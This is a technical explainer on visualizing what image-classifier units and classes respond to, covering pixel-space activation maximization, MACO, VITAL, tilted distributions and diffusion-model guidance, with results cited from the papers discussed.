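# Using diffusion models to visualize what image classifier units and classes respond to

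## What does a picture of a classifier unit show, and what does a diffusion model add?

Feature visualization means producing an image that strongly excites a chosen part of a neural network, to learn what that part responds to. Most of this work studies image classifiers, which take in a picture's colour values and return a score for each class on a fixed list. The standard list comes from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Early methods adjusted the image's pixels directly. More recent methods still aim to excite part of the classifier, but they use a diffusion model, the kind of generative model behind text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, to keep the image looking like a photograph. The resulting images are usually much easier to look at, but both networks shape them, and a viewer can't tell at a glance which network contributed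 what.

### One unit as an example

A classifier computes in layers, and each layer turns the numbers from the layer below into new numbers. A *unit* is any single number in the classifier, including its outputs, that one can try to make large: a neuron, a channel (the output of one filter, pooled over the picture), a class score (called a *logit*), or a learned direction (a particular weighted sum of neurons). In ResNet-50, a common convolutional classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the 2,048 neurons in the layer just before it, plus a constant, so a neuron with a large positive weight for a class raises that class's logit whenever it is active.

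Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, studied which of those neurons pick up the object itself and which pick up its surroundings. They used a ResNet-50 trained on deliberately perturbed images (adversarial training). For each class they ranked the neurons by average activation times weight and kept the top five. They then showed crowd workers the five photographs that excited each neuron most, with heatmaps of where the activation came from. Five workers judged each case. A neuron counted as *spurious* for a class if most workers placed what was highlighted outside the main object, and as *core* if most placed it on the object. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes, producing 4,370 core and 630 spurious class-neuron pairs. "Spurious" means only that the thing is not part of the object. An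 earlier wording, about what could be removed without changing the label, had led workers to call a dog's limbs spurious.

One of the neurons labelled spurious belongs to the class "fiddler crab". In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) started from a photograph of a fiddler crab and used a diffusion model to raise or lower the neuron's activation while keeping the crab nearly unchanged. Raising the activation added sand, and lowering it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed a great deal with the activation, so "sand" seems a fair name for the unit. The neuron's heatmap supports this, since 86% of it fell on the background, against 50% for a core neuron of the same class. They note that their method mainly changes the background, which raises this share for core neurons too, so the gap between the two neurons is more informative than either percentage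 alone.

New pictures are useful because the photographs that excite a neuron most may not reveal what it responds to. Photographs of fiddler crabs on a beach contain crabs, sand, shadows and wet ground, and any of them could be the cause. Singla and Feizi show a case in which the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and only an image they had altered to raise the neuron's value showed that the wires were the relevant part. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) notes that a neuron may also respond to something the dataset barely contains.

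### Activation maximization and where it goes wrong

The direct way to make such a picture is *activation maximization*, a search for an input that makes the chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. Write a(x) for the unit's activation on image x. The search looks for the x with the largest a(x), and it proceeds by gradient ascent:

```
x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x
```

This is like ordinary neural-network training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) explains that the derivative of the activation with respect to a pixel shows how to change that pixel's colour to increase the neuron's response. Repeating this process a few hundred or a thousand times, with a small step size η, raises the activation to a local maximum, so a different starting image can lead to a different picture. Since one neuron may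 respond to several kinds of thing, a single picture may show only one of them.

When the unit stands for a class, one can maximize either its logit or its probability. The softmax function computes the probability by exponentiating the class's logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. The probability of "fiddler crab" can therefore rise because its own logit grew or because the logits of other classes fell. A picture made by maximizing the probability may partly show the absence of other crabs, so Zhu and Cangelosi maximize the logit.

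Without any constraint, the search rarely produces an image of sand. It usually produces an *adversarial perturbation*, a small, meaningless-looking change to the image that sharply changes the classifier's output. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value moves by a tiny amount δ in whichever direction raises the activation, the activation grows, to first order, by δ times the sum of the 150,528 absolute gradient values. No single pixel changes enough for a person to notice, but the effects add up. Putting recognizable sand into the image would take a coordinated change across thousands of neighbouring pixels, and the objective doesn't favour that over the scattered change.

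Zhu and Cangelosi observe that the gradient often has large components at high spatial frequencies, meaning patterns that flip from one pixel to the next, whereas natural images mostly vary slowly. Following the gradient therefore moves the image away from anything a camera could produce. The unit responds strongly to the result, but a person learns very little from looking at it.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

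A diffusion model learns to remove noise. To make its training examples, one takes a clean image x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε, an independent random number for each colour value. At step t of the *forward process* the noisy image is

```
xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε
```

Here ᾱₜ is a fixed schedule that falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last step T, when nothing visible remains of the photograph. A network ε_θ(xₜ, t) learns to predict the noise added to a randomly chosen photograph at a randomly chosen step, with squared error as the loss.

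A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the image. Solving the formula above for x₀, with the predicted noise in place of the true noise, gives the *denoised estimate*:

```
x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ
```

The diffusion model and the classifier connect mainly through x̂₀, the estimate of the clean image. An ordinary classifier has seen only clean photographs, so its output for a half-noised image is unreliable. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore give it x̂₀ instead of xₜ. This estimate is rough early in sampling. Because the diffusion model is trained to minimize squared error, x̂₀ is an average over all the clean images that could lie behind xₜ, and that average is blurry when there is a lot of noise. The formula for x̂₀ also multiplies any error in the predicted noise by √((1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ), which is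 about 1.7 when ᾱₜ is 0.25 and about 10 when it is 0.01.

To generate a new image one starts from pure noise and works backwards. In the original scheme each backward step draws at random from a Gaussian distribution whose mean comes from the network. A later scheme, DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), drops the randomness:

```
xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)
```

At each step, deterministic DDIM sampling estimates the clean image, then adds back the predicted noise in the slightly smaller amount that the next step needs. The starting noise is the only source of randomness, and the final image is a fixed, differentiable function of it. One can therefore ask how to change the starting noise so that a classifier unit responds more to the final image, which is a much better question than how to change the pixels. This takes more computation because the derivative has to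 pass through every step, and Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein put the minimum for good images at about 20 steps.

Stable Diffusion and similar models use *latent diffusion* to reduce computation. An encoder compresses the image into a smaller array z, noising and denoising take place on z, and a decoder turns the finished z₀ back into an image. The formulas stay the same with z in place of x. The classifier still takes pixels as input, so its gradient must also be backpropagated through the decoder.

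A text prompt can also guide these models, which is called *text conditioning*. A text encoder turns the prompt into a matrix C with one row per word fragment, and the denoising network uses this matrix in its cross-attention layers. Each of these layers computes the similarity between every image position and every word fragment, then passes information from the text to each position in proportion. The similarities show which parts of the image each word affects. For the prompt "an image of a Chevrolet Corvette ZR1 2012 driving on a race track", the similarity maps for the car's name highlight the car.

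Even so, images often follow the prompt only loosely, and *classifier-free guidance* strengthens its pull. The network makes two noise predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

```
ε̂ = ε_θ(zₜ, t, C) + w · (ε_θ(zₜ, t, C) − ε_θ(zₜ, t, ∅))
```

With w = 0 this is the plain conditional prediction, and larger values push it further towards the text. The name "classifier-free guidance" can be confusing here. It means that the method uses no external classifier, so the weight w is unrelated to the influence of a classifier under study.

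### A picture has to excite the unit and be readable

Before diffusion models, researchers had already limited the search to images that a learned generator network could produce. A survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), subjectively judged these images to have more natural colours and more realistic overall structure than those from earlier methods. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) objects that with any such learned prior, one can't separate the contribution of the network under study from that of the generator. The objection also applies to diffusion models, probably more strongly, because they are better at making pictures. A diffusion model that can complete a convincing beach from a faint hint will do so whether or not the classifier responds to the details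 it adds.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) state this conflict formally in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Among all distributions of images whose average activation reaches a target m, they look for the one closest to the distribution p of natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another). The solution is p reweighted by exp(β × activation), known as the *tilted distribution*, where β grows with m. If β is zero, the samples are ordinary photographs unrelated to the unit. As m rises, the samples tend towards noise. Useful pictures come from between these extremes, but the theory does not determine m, so the user has to choose it.

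On the sand neuron, Singla and Feizi's pixel-space search, which they call a feature attack, reaches a higher activation than the diffusion-based picture does, but it shows mostly artificial patterns. According to Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, such images mostly lower the classifier's confidence in the associated class, presumably because the patterns disturb other neurons that feed the same logit. The crowd workers also seem to have found these "amplified" images of little use. In their written reasons, they mentioned the "highlighted" heatmaps more than 1,200 times and the amplified images 29 times. This is weak evidence, because their instructions told them to use the amplified images only when the heatmaps were unclear.

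The picture of sand is more useful for debugging a classifier that will be used on photographs, because that is the form in which the unit will cause mistakes. But a full account of what the unit computes has to include the artificial pattern, which a diffusion model hides. *DiG-IN* is meant for debugging and searches only for failures among natural-looking images. It acknowledges that this search could miss a concept unknown to Stable Diffusion, and that one of its neuron pictures shows the model's well-known trouble with hands and feet.

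The far end is *prior dominance*, in which the picture depends mainly on the diffusion model and little on the classifier. Prompts can easily cause this, because a text-to-image model given the words "fiddler crab" will draw one, sand included, without any classifier. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues therefore use a diffusion model that receives no class information, so whatever makes the image look like the target class has to come from the classifier. This guards against the crudest form of prior dominance, but the diffusion model still determines how sand looks and what else appears on a beach.

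Researchers have combined classifiers with diffusion models in four main ways. The first steers each denoising step by computing the classifier's gradient through the denoised estimate and shifting the sample slightly along it. The second leaves the sampler unchanged and optimizes its inputs, the starting noise and the text conditioning, by differentiating through the whole deterministic run, as *DiG-IN* does. The third optimizes only a text prompt, searching for one whose images excite the unit. The fourth edits a real photograph until the classifier assigns it to another class, keeping the edit realistic and as small as possible, which produces a *visual counterfactual*.

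## Why does optimizing pixels fail on large classifiers?

Gradient ascent on pixels has always needed modifications to work, and a few were enough to make it usable on the convolutional networks of the mid-2010s. VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers from 2014, is the usual example. The same modifications fail on the networks that replaced it. Fel and colleagues give as examples ResNet50V2, a later convolutional network, and the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches, represents each patch as a vector, and mixes information between patches at every layer.

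### The usual repairs

The simplest repair subtracts a penalty from the objective:

```
x* = argmax a(x) − λ · R(x)
```

R measures how unnatural the image looks, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalizes pixel-level noise. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both also suppress sharp edges, which a unit may respond to. Some researchers therefore switched to a bilateral filter, which smooths an image but keeps its edges. Others smoothed the gradient instead of the image, which still allows a fine pattern to appear if the gradient points towards it at many steps in a row.

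A small change to an optimized image often makes the activation collapse. To address this, the search maximizes the average activation over many copies of the image, each randomly and slightly shifted, rotated or rescaled, so a pattern that works only at one exact position barely raises the average.

The Fourier parameterization, which Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017, changes the variables of the search. The Fourier transform F rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from slow ones that span the whole picture to fast ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The search adjusts an array z of wave coefficients, and the method multiplies each one by a fixed weight w that is larger for slower waves:

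```
x = F⁻¹(z · w)
```

This change of variables leaves every image reachable, so it is not a penalty, but it changes how quickly the search moves in each direction. By the chain rule, a gradient step of size η in z moves the image's own coefficient by η · w² times the gradient with respect to that coefficient, so low-frequency waves, which have larger w, grow much faster than high-frequency ones. Optimization researchers call this *preconditioning*.

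### What happens on deeper networks

Olah and colleagues combined the Fourier parameterization with at least a dozen random transformations to get good pictures from VGG. Deeper networks need more and stronger transformations, and according to Fel and colleagues, no number is enough on modern architectures. To find the cause, they used the Fourier method to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 class logits of a ViT. They then compared the average strength of each frequency in these pictures with that in ImageNet photographs. The optimized pictures had far more energy in the high frequencies. Fel and colleagues didn't observe this excess in VGG or in LeNet, a much older and smaller network.

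They conjecture that the fixed weight w stops working when the network is too deep. This fits the formula, because the weight slows the growth of fast waves but doesn't limit how large they can get, so a gradient that favours them for hundreds of steps will eventually fill the picture with them. They also note that adversarially robust classifiers show these patterns less often.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that activation maximization on large networks also tends to fill the picture with copies of the same fragment. This is expected when a unit's value is pooled over the picture, since ten beaks then give a higher value than one.

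The same study also compared how ResNet50 represents photographs and optimized pictures of five dog breeds. It recorded the activations in the network's second-to-last layer and projected them onto a plane with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points close together. The photographs formed five clusters, one per breed, while the Fourier pictures of all five breeds landed on a single spot away from the clusters. Distances in a t-SNE projection are not reliable, but this result suggests that the Fourier pictures have a lot in common that is unrelated to breed.

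Even the classifier under study often fails to recognize the optimized pictures. ResNet50 assigned only 21% of the Fourier pictures to the class whose logit the search had maximized. The search raises the target logit, but nothing stops it from raising other logits even more.

Vision transformers have a further problem that depends on which units are visualized. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) tried to visualize the queries, keys and values, the vectors a transformer computes for each patch to decide what information to pass between patches. Even with a total-variation penalty, random shifts, random colour changes and added Gaussian noise, high-frequency patterns dominated the pictures, and those from early layers looked no different from those from deep ones.

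The same method worked on the feed-forward layers, where the network expands each patch's 768 numbers to 3,072 before compressing them again. The pictures there went from textures in early layers to whole objects in late ones. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that the network packs many concepts into each of the 768 numbers, and that the wider layer has room to separate them. If so, some unreadable pictures accurately show units that have no single meaning, and a better prior would not make them readable.

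### MACO: fix the magnitudes, search the phases

Fel and colleagues replaced the fixed weight with a hard constraint. Their method is called MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), and it uses the fact that each Fourier coefficient consists of two numbers. The *magnitude* r is the strength of the wave, and the *phase* φ is its position, meaning where its peaks fall. Psychophysics experiments suggest that people recognize objects mainly from phase, so MACO takes the magnitudes from photographs and leaves only the phases free:

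```
φ* = argmax E_τ [ a( τ( F⁻¹( r · e^(iφ) ) ) ) ],   r = average of |F(x)| over photographs
```

The procedure is short:

1. Average the magnitude of each wave over a set of natural images such as ImageNet. This needs doing only once.
2. Combine these magnitudes with the current phases and invert the transform to get an image.
3. Apply a random transformation τ, which crops the image to about a quarter of its size on average, enlarges the crop, and adds a little uniform noise.
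4. Pass the result through the classifier, backpropagate the unit's activation to the phases, and update them. The published setting repeats this for 256 steps.

High-frequency energy can no longer build up, because every wave keeps the average strength it has in natural images. The method also halves the number of free variables and removes λ and w. Averaging the pixel gradients over the run also gives a *transparency mask*, which fades out regions that the search hardly touched.

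Fel and colleagues compared 500 class pictures per method on three networks: ResNetV2, a ViT and FlexiViT, a ViT that accepts several patch sizes. They excluded every method with a learned image prior because they reasoned that such a prior would automatically win on realism. Among other measures, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images inside a separate network and is lower when the sets are more alike. MACO lowered FID only modestly, from 258 to 242 on the ViT and from 318 to 313 on ResNetV2.

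The gains were larger when the pictures were tested on six other classifiers. For pictures made from ResNetV2, these classifiers named the intended class 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% to 64% for the Fourier method. For pictures made from the ViT, the ranges were 48% to 84% and 25% to 62%. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one network would probably not transfer this well. But the test favors pictures of features that all the networks share, and people debugging a classifier are often looking for quirks specific to that network.

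They also ran an online experiment with 191 participants, excluding 17 who scored significantly below chance. On each trial, a participant saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and judged which copy would excite the unit more. The units were 19 ImageNet classes, such as "llama" and "broccoli", each in VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT, which made 57 trials per person. One group saw Fourier pictures of the unit, two groups saw MACO pictures (one with the mask and one without), and a control group saw none.

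Compared with the control group, which saw no pictures, MACO pictures without the mask multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about 2.5, and those with the mask by about 2. The Fourier pictures gave no significant improvement. The ViT was the hardest network to predict, and the odds of a correct choice were about 1.6 times higher for ResNet50 than for the ViT.

This is better evidence than any of the automatic scores, because it tests whether the picture helps a person predict the unit's behavior. It is weaker evidence about the ViT in particular, because the regression behind these figures assumes that a picture helps by the same factor on every network, and a version with separate effects fitted almost equally well. The test also depends on where the squares go. In a pilot with a different placement, participants who saw no pictures were already right 83% of the time.

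In an ablation on FlexiViT, the full method reached a target logit of about 5.1. Removing the mask, the crops and the noise in turn raised the logit to 11.7 but moved the images further from real images of the class. The most readable images therefore did not activate the unit most strongly.

### VITAL: match the features of real images

Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, searches for an image whose features inside the network are distributed like those of real images, instead of one that maximizes the activation. For a class, the reference set is 50 random training photographs of that class. For an inner neuron, it is the 50 image patches that activate the neuron most, each from a different photograph.

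The comparison runs channel by channel, in about five layers. In each of these layers, a channel produces one activation z_i for every position i in the picture. VITAL sorts the channel's activations for each reference image and averages the sorted lists, which gives a single list of target values t from smallest to largest. It then pairs the smallest activation in the generated image with the smallest target, the next smallest with the next, and so on:

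```
loss = (1/P) · Σᵢ (zᵢ − t_rank(i))²
```

P is the number of positions and rank(i) is the place of zᵢ in the sorted order. The optimizer changes the pixels to reduce this loss, summed over channels and layers, plus small penalties on total variation and overall pixel size. A picture with twenty beaks has too many strong activations in the beak channel, so the loss pushes the extra ones down. The loss constrains how many positions are active and how strongly, but not where they are. That probably explains some of VITAL's failures, which include images of ambulances, vacuum cleaners and other objects with a complicated layout.

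If most photographs that excite a beak neuron also contain grass, matching their features will reproduce the grass too. For inner neurons, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its *relevance* to the neuron, which it computes with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the neuron's value and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs according to their contribution. In one example, features for an animal's ears and for the background are both strongly active, but only the ear features get high relevance for an ear neuron.

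The main comparison covers five networks, with three pictures per class and method. The table below gives two of the measures, in percent. "Own class" is the share of pictures that the network under study assigns to the intended class. "CLIP" is the share that CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, assigns to that class. The last column gives the CLIP share for real photographs that the network under study classifies correctly. ViT-L-16 and ViT-L-32 are large vision transformers with patches of 16 and 32 pixels.

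| Network | Own class, MACO | Own class, VITAL | CLIP, MACO | CLIP, VITAL | CLIP, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.4 | 99.9 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 66.1 | 99.97 | 7.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 9.2 | 99.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3 | 99.8 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9 | 89.6 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

MACO's results here are hard to reconcile with those of Fel and colleagues, who reported that other classifiers recognized most of its pictures. The two papers used different networks, image sizes and optimizers, and neither explains the gap. MACO also seems very sensitive to its settings. Görgün and colleagues found its pictures easier to read at 1,024 pixels than at 224, yet ResNet50 recognized only 2.1% of the larger ones. I'd treat the size of VITAL's lead as uncertain, though VITAL leads on every network.

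The "own class" column is also weak evidence that the pictures are readable. DeepInversion, an earlier method that also matches feature statistics, scored 100% in that column on DenseNet121, but CLIP recognized only 10% of those pictures.

In one study, 58 volunteers rated how well class pictures fitted a word and how well pictures of inner neurons fitted the patches that excite those neurons. They also described some class pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks, and its median similarity between the free descriptions and the true class name was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods. These tasks measure whether people recognize the content of the pictures. A second study, with 42 participants, repeated the covered-photograph test on ResNet50. For nine inner neurons, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with Fourier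 pictures. The paper gives no score for people who saw no pictures, so we can't tell how much any of the methods helped.

VITAL uses no generative model, but its reference photographs act as a strong prior. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the reference set, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 67% to 47%, while ResNet50 still assigned 99.9% of the pictures to the intended class. Because the pictures changed noticeably but ResNet50's classifications did not, those classifications can't show which version better explains the classifier.

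By default, VITAL applies no relevance weighting to classes. For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, it then draws the whole mushroom. With the weighting, mostly the cap and the colour of the spore print remain. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a picture that people understand easily and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning.

### A single best image can be far from typical

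Zhou and colleagues make a more general objection, which applies even to a sensible regularizer. Take the penalized search from above and define a probability distribution from its objective:

```
π(x) ∝ exp( a(x) − λ · R(x) )
```

The logarithm of π is the search objective plus a constant, so the search returns the *mode* of π, its single most probable point. The regularizer therefore also acts as a prior, with density proportional to exp(−λ · R(x)). A total-variation penalty favours smooth images, so the result reflects both what the unit responds to and the penalty's bias toward smoothness. Fel and colleagues call hand-made regularization faithful because it depends only on the model under study. By this argument, that is too generous, although a smoothness penalty clearly adds less content than a generator that can produce a beach.

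The mode may also be a poor representative of π. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. Its density is highest at zero, but its samples lie close to a sphere of radius √d. The probability that a sample falls within half that radius of zero is at most exp(−9d/64). For a 224 by 224 colour image, d is 150,528, so the radius is about 388 and the probability is below 10⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰. The most probable single image of pure noise is a flat grey square, but sampling will practically never produce it.

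The Gaussian example shows that a correct prior and a perfect optimizer don't guarantee a typical image, though it doesn't prove that the best image for a given unit is atypical. An atypical image can still be useful, much as a caricature can, and the gains people made with MACO pictures are evidence of that. But a viewer may mistake such an image for an ordinary example of what excites the unit.

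MACO and VITAL both return a single optimized image, and Zhou and colleagues classify them that way. MACO's pictures are unusual because they have the average spectrum of real photographs, which hardly any single photograph matches at every frequency. VITAL optimizes its image to match an average of sorted activations from 50 images. Its users can get some variety by grouping a class's photographs into clusters and making one picture per cluster. Diffusion models make it practical to instead draw many images at random from a distribution that favours images the unit responds to strongly.

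### What remains for a diffusion prior to improve

Optimizing pixels fails most clearly on inner units. The supplement to *VITAL* compares generated pictures for 90 inner neurons of ResNet50 with the 50 real images that excite each neuron most. The probability that a random generated picture excites the neuron more than a random one of these real images was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. The Fourier method and MACO are designed to maximize activation, yet their pictures usually excited the neuron less than the real images did. The supplement also reports that people had little confidence when they interpreted VITAL's pictures of inner neurons, and that on ViT-L-32 some classes, such as "scorpion" and "water snake", were not clearly visible.

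One channel in ResNet50 responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, and a single MACO picture blends them. VITAL can separate the two, but only by first clustering the photographs that excite the channel, so it can't reveal a cause that is missing from the dataset. MACO needs no such photographs, but it keeps its pictures to the spectrum of natural images, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture, for instance of a spurious feature, may have to depart from that spectrum.

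MACO and VITAL are both fairly fast. Görgün and colleagues report 23 to 28 seconds per picture for MACO, about 40 seconds for a VITAL picture of a class, and two or three minutes for a VITAL picture of an inner neuron. Zhou and colleagues also used MACO as the optimization baseline in their diffusion experiments on DINOv3, a large self-supervised vision model. A diffusion method that only improved realism would be a weak result. The covered-photograph test is harder to pass by realism alone, and neither the MACO nor the VITAL study used it on the inner units of a vision transformer.

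## How does a classifier steer a diffusion model step by step?

Generating many images that favour a unit, instead of searching for the single best one, requires a formula for the distribution of such images and a procedure for sampling from it. When the unit is a class, Bayes' rule gives the formula, and a pretrained diffusion model provides half of what the procedure needs.

### The tilted distribution

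Let p(x) be the diffusion prior, the distribution of images that the diffusion model produces, and let p(y|x) be the probability that the classifier assigns to class y on image x. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of images of class y:

```
p(x | y) = p(x) · p(y | x) / p(y)
```

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to the image removes p(y), which is the same for every image:

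```
∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)
```

A *score* is the gradient of a log-probability, and it points towards more probable images. The diffusion model provides the first score on the right, which equals −ε_θ(xₜ, t) / √(1 − ᾱₜ) for a noisy image xₜ. The predicted noise points away from plausible images, so subtracting it moves the image back towards them. The classifier provides the other score. Multiplying the classifier's score by a number β, the *guidance strength*, changes its influence, and the target becomes p(x) · p(y|x)^β.

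The factor p(y|x)^β is the same as exp(β · log p(y|x)), and nothing in that expression requires a class. Putting the activation a(x) of any unit in place of log p(y|x) gives the general form of the tilted distribution:

```
q_β(x) = p(x) · exp(β · a(x)) / Z(β)
```

Z(β) is the average of exp(β · a(x)) over the prior, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. If two images are equally probable under the prior and one has an activation higher by 1, that image is e^β times as probable as the other after tilting.

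A simple example uses "images" that consist of a single number. Let the prior be the standard normal distribution N(0, 1), with a(x) = x and β = 2. The prior's density is proportional to exp(−x²/2). Multiplying it by exp(2x) gives a constant times exp(−(x − 2)²/2), so the tilted distribution is N(2, 1). The average activation rises from 0 to 2, the spread stays the same, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior is 2²/2 = 2 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

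No other distribution reaches an average activation of 2 at a lower cost. The proof takes one line. For any distribution q, split log(q/p) into log(q/q_β) + log(q_β/p), and note that the second logarithm is β · a(x) − log Z(β). Averaging over q gives

```
KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ q_β) + β · E_q[a] − log Z(β)
```

The last two terms are the same for all distributions with the same average activation, so the total is smallest when KL(q ‖ q_β) is zero, which happens only when q is q_β. Raising the average above the target doesn't help, because with a positive β it makes the middle term larger. In the example, the last two terms are 2 · 2 − 2 = 2 nats, which matches the direct calculation.

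### Tilting compared with keeping the top images

The most common way to illustrate a unit is to run a dataset through the classifier and keep the images whose activation passes a threshold, or the K images with the strongest activations. This requires no generator. In the idealized version, thresholding samples from the prior restricted to activations above the threshold. If activations follow N(0, 1) under the prior, an average activation of 2 requires a threshold of about 1.57, which only 5.8% of the prior exceeds. The resulting KL divergence from the prior is −log 0.058, or about 2.85 nats, compared with 2 nats for tilting.

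The selected images also cluster just above the threshold. In the example, 41% of them lie within 0.25 of it, compared with only 14% of the tilted samples that pass the same threshold. A set of top images can therefore consist largely of images that barely passed, and moving the threshold slightly replaces many of them. Zhou and colleagues show that the KL divergence between two such selections can be infinite even when their thresholds are almost equal, because the stricter selection gives zero probability to images that the looser one includes. Tilted distributions, by contrast, change smoothly with β.

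In a test of these predictions on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, hard selection placed 1.9% of its samples in a thin shell just above the threshold at an average activation of 7, compared with 0.8% for tilting. At an average of 5, the two percentages were nearly equal. The test mostly confirms the theorems in a setting that satisfies their assumptions, so it provides little evidence about photographs.

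Hard selection is also the right method if every image must exceed the threshold, because tilting guarantees only the average activation. In the example, about a third of the samples from N(2, 1) fall below 1.57 and 2.3% have a negative activation, so a viewer needs several samples and their activations to judge the unit. Real photographs also have the advantage that no generator invented their content. Drawing photographs from a dataset with probability proportional to exp(β · a(x)) would approximate the tilted distribution, but for a unit that rarely responds, almost all the probability would fall on a handful of photographs. A diffusion model helps mainly because it isn't limited to a finite collection of images.

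### A classifier trained on noisy images

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, turned the sum of two scores into a practical sampler. They wanted better images and had no interest in explaining the classifier. Because the sampler needs a classifier gradient at every noise level, they trained a special classifier on noisy images, using the same noise schedule as the diffusion model. Sampling starts from pure noise and repeats three operations:

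1. The diffusion model computes the mean μ and variance Σ of the Gaussian from which the next, slightly cleaner image would normally come.
2. The classifier computes g = ∇ log p(y|xₜ), the direction in which the noisy image becomes more typical of class y.
3. The sampler draws the next image from a Gaussian with mean μ + β · Σ · g and the same variance Σ.

The third operation works like the one-number example. Over a small step, log p(y|x) is approximately linear with slope g, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function shifts its mean without changing its variance. The approximation improves as the steps get smaller.

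Deterministic DDIM sampling has no Gaussian to shift, so the classifier's gradient changes the noise prediction instead:

```
ε̂ = ε_θ(xₜ, t) − β · √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)
```

β = 1, the value that follows from Bayes' rule, was too weak in the tests on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. With a diffusion model that received no class information, the classifier gave the requested class a probability of around 50% on the finished images, yet the images did not look like that class. Increasing β to 10 raised the probability to nearly 100% and produced recognizable images. FID, where lower is better, was 26.2 without guidance, 33.0 at β = 1 and 12.0 at β = 10. Recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover, fell from 0.63 without guidance to 0.44 at β = 10, so the images were less diverse.

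Dhariwal and Nichol justified the larger β by pointing out that it corresponds to raising p(y|x) to the power β. This is true for clean images, but the sampler works on noisy ones. Sampling from the distribution reweighted by p(y|x)^β would require reweighting the clean images and then adding noise, whereas guidance reweights images that are already noisy. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove in *What does guidance do?* that the two orders give different results when β exceeds 1, even if the classifier and the diffusion model are both perfect.

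The simplest example has two classes of images that don't overlap. The true probability of the target class is 1 for each of its images and 0 for all others. Raising these values to any positive power β leaves them unchanged, so the tilted distribution is the same for every positive β. Yet as β grows, the guided samples pile up at the edge of the target class farthest from the other class. The classifier assigns the same probability to every image in the target class, so the sampler alone causes this drift towards extreme examples.

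A picture made with strong guidance may therefore look like a caricature of a class for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that for any nonzero error in the diffusion model's scores, there are cases in which strong enough guidance produces samples outside the range of the data. Under strong guidance, sampling paths overshoot the data and then return, and a small error while they are outside can prevent the return. Their rule of thumb is to use the largest β at which the path doesn't overshoot. The proofs cover only simple mixtures, so it is still unclear how much of the exaggeration in real guided images has this cause.

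A classifier trained on noisy images is a different network from the one under study, so a picture made with it would explain the wrong network. Training one also takes more than 200 GPU hours for ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. Image generation soon moved to classifier-free guidance, which achieved a similar trade-off between quality and diversity in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022).

### An ordinary classifier on the denoised estimate

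The way around noisy images came from a different problem. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems*, wanted to recover a clean image from a corrupted measurement, such as a blurred photograph. Any function that can judge a clean image can take the place of their measurement, including an ordinary classifier. Methods that steer a diffusion model with an existing network in this way go by the name *training-free guidance*. At each noise level, the procedure is as follows:

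1. Predict the noise in xₜ and compute the denoised estimate x̂₀.
2. Feed x̂₀ to the classifier and read the unit's activation a(x̂₀).
3. Backpropagate the activation through the classifier to x̂₀, and from there through the denoising network to xₜ. The result is g = ∇ₓₜ a(x̂₀).
4. Take the usual denoising step, shifted along g by an amount that β controls.

Zhou and colleagues' sampler EnergyDPS belongs to this family, with the activation of a learned feature direction as a(x).

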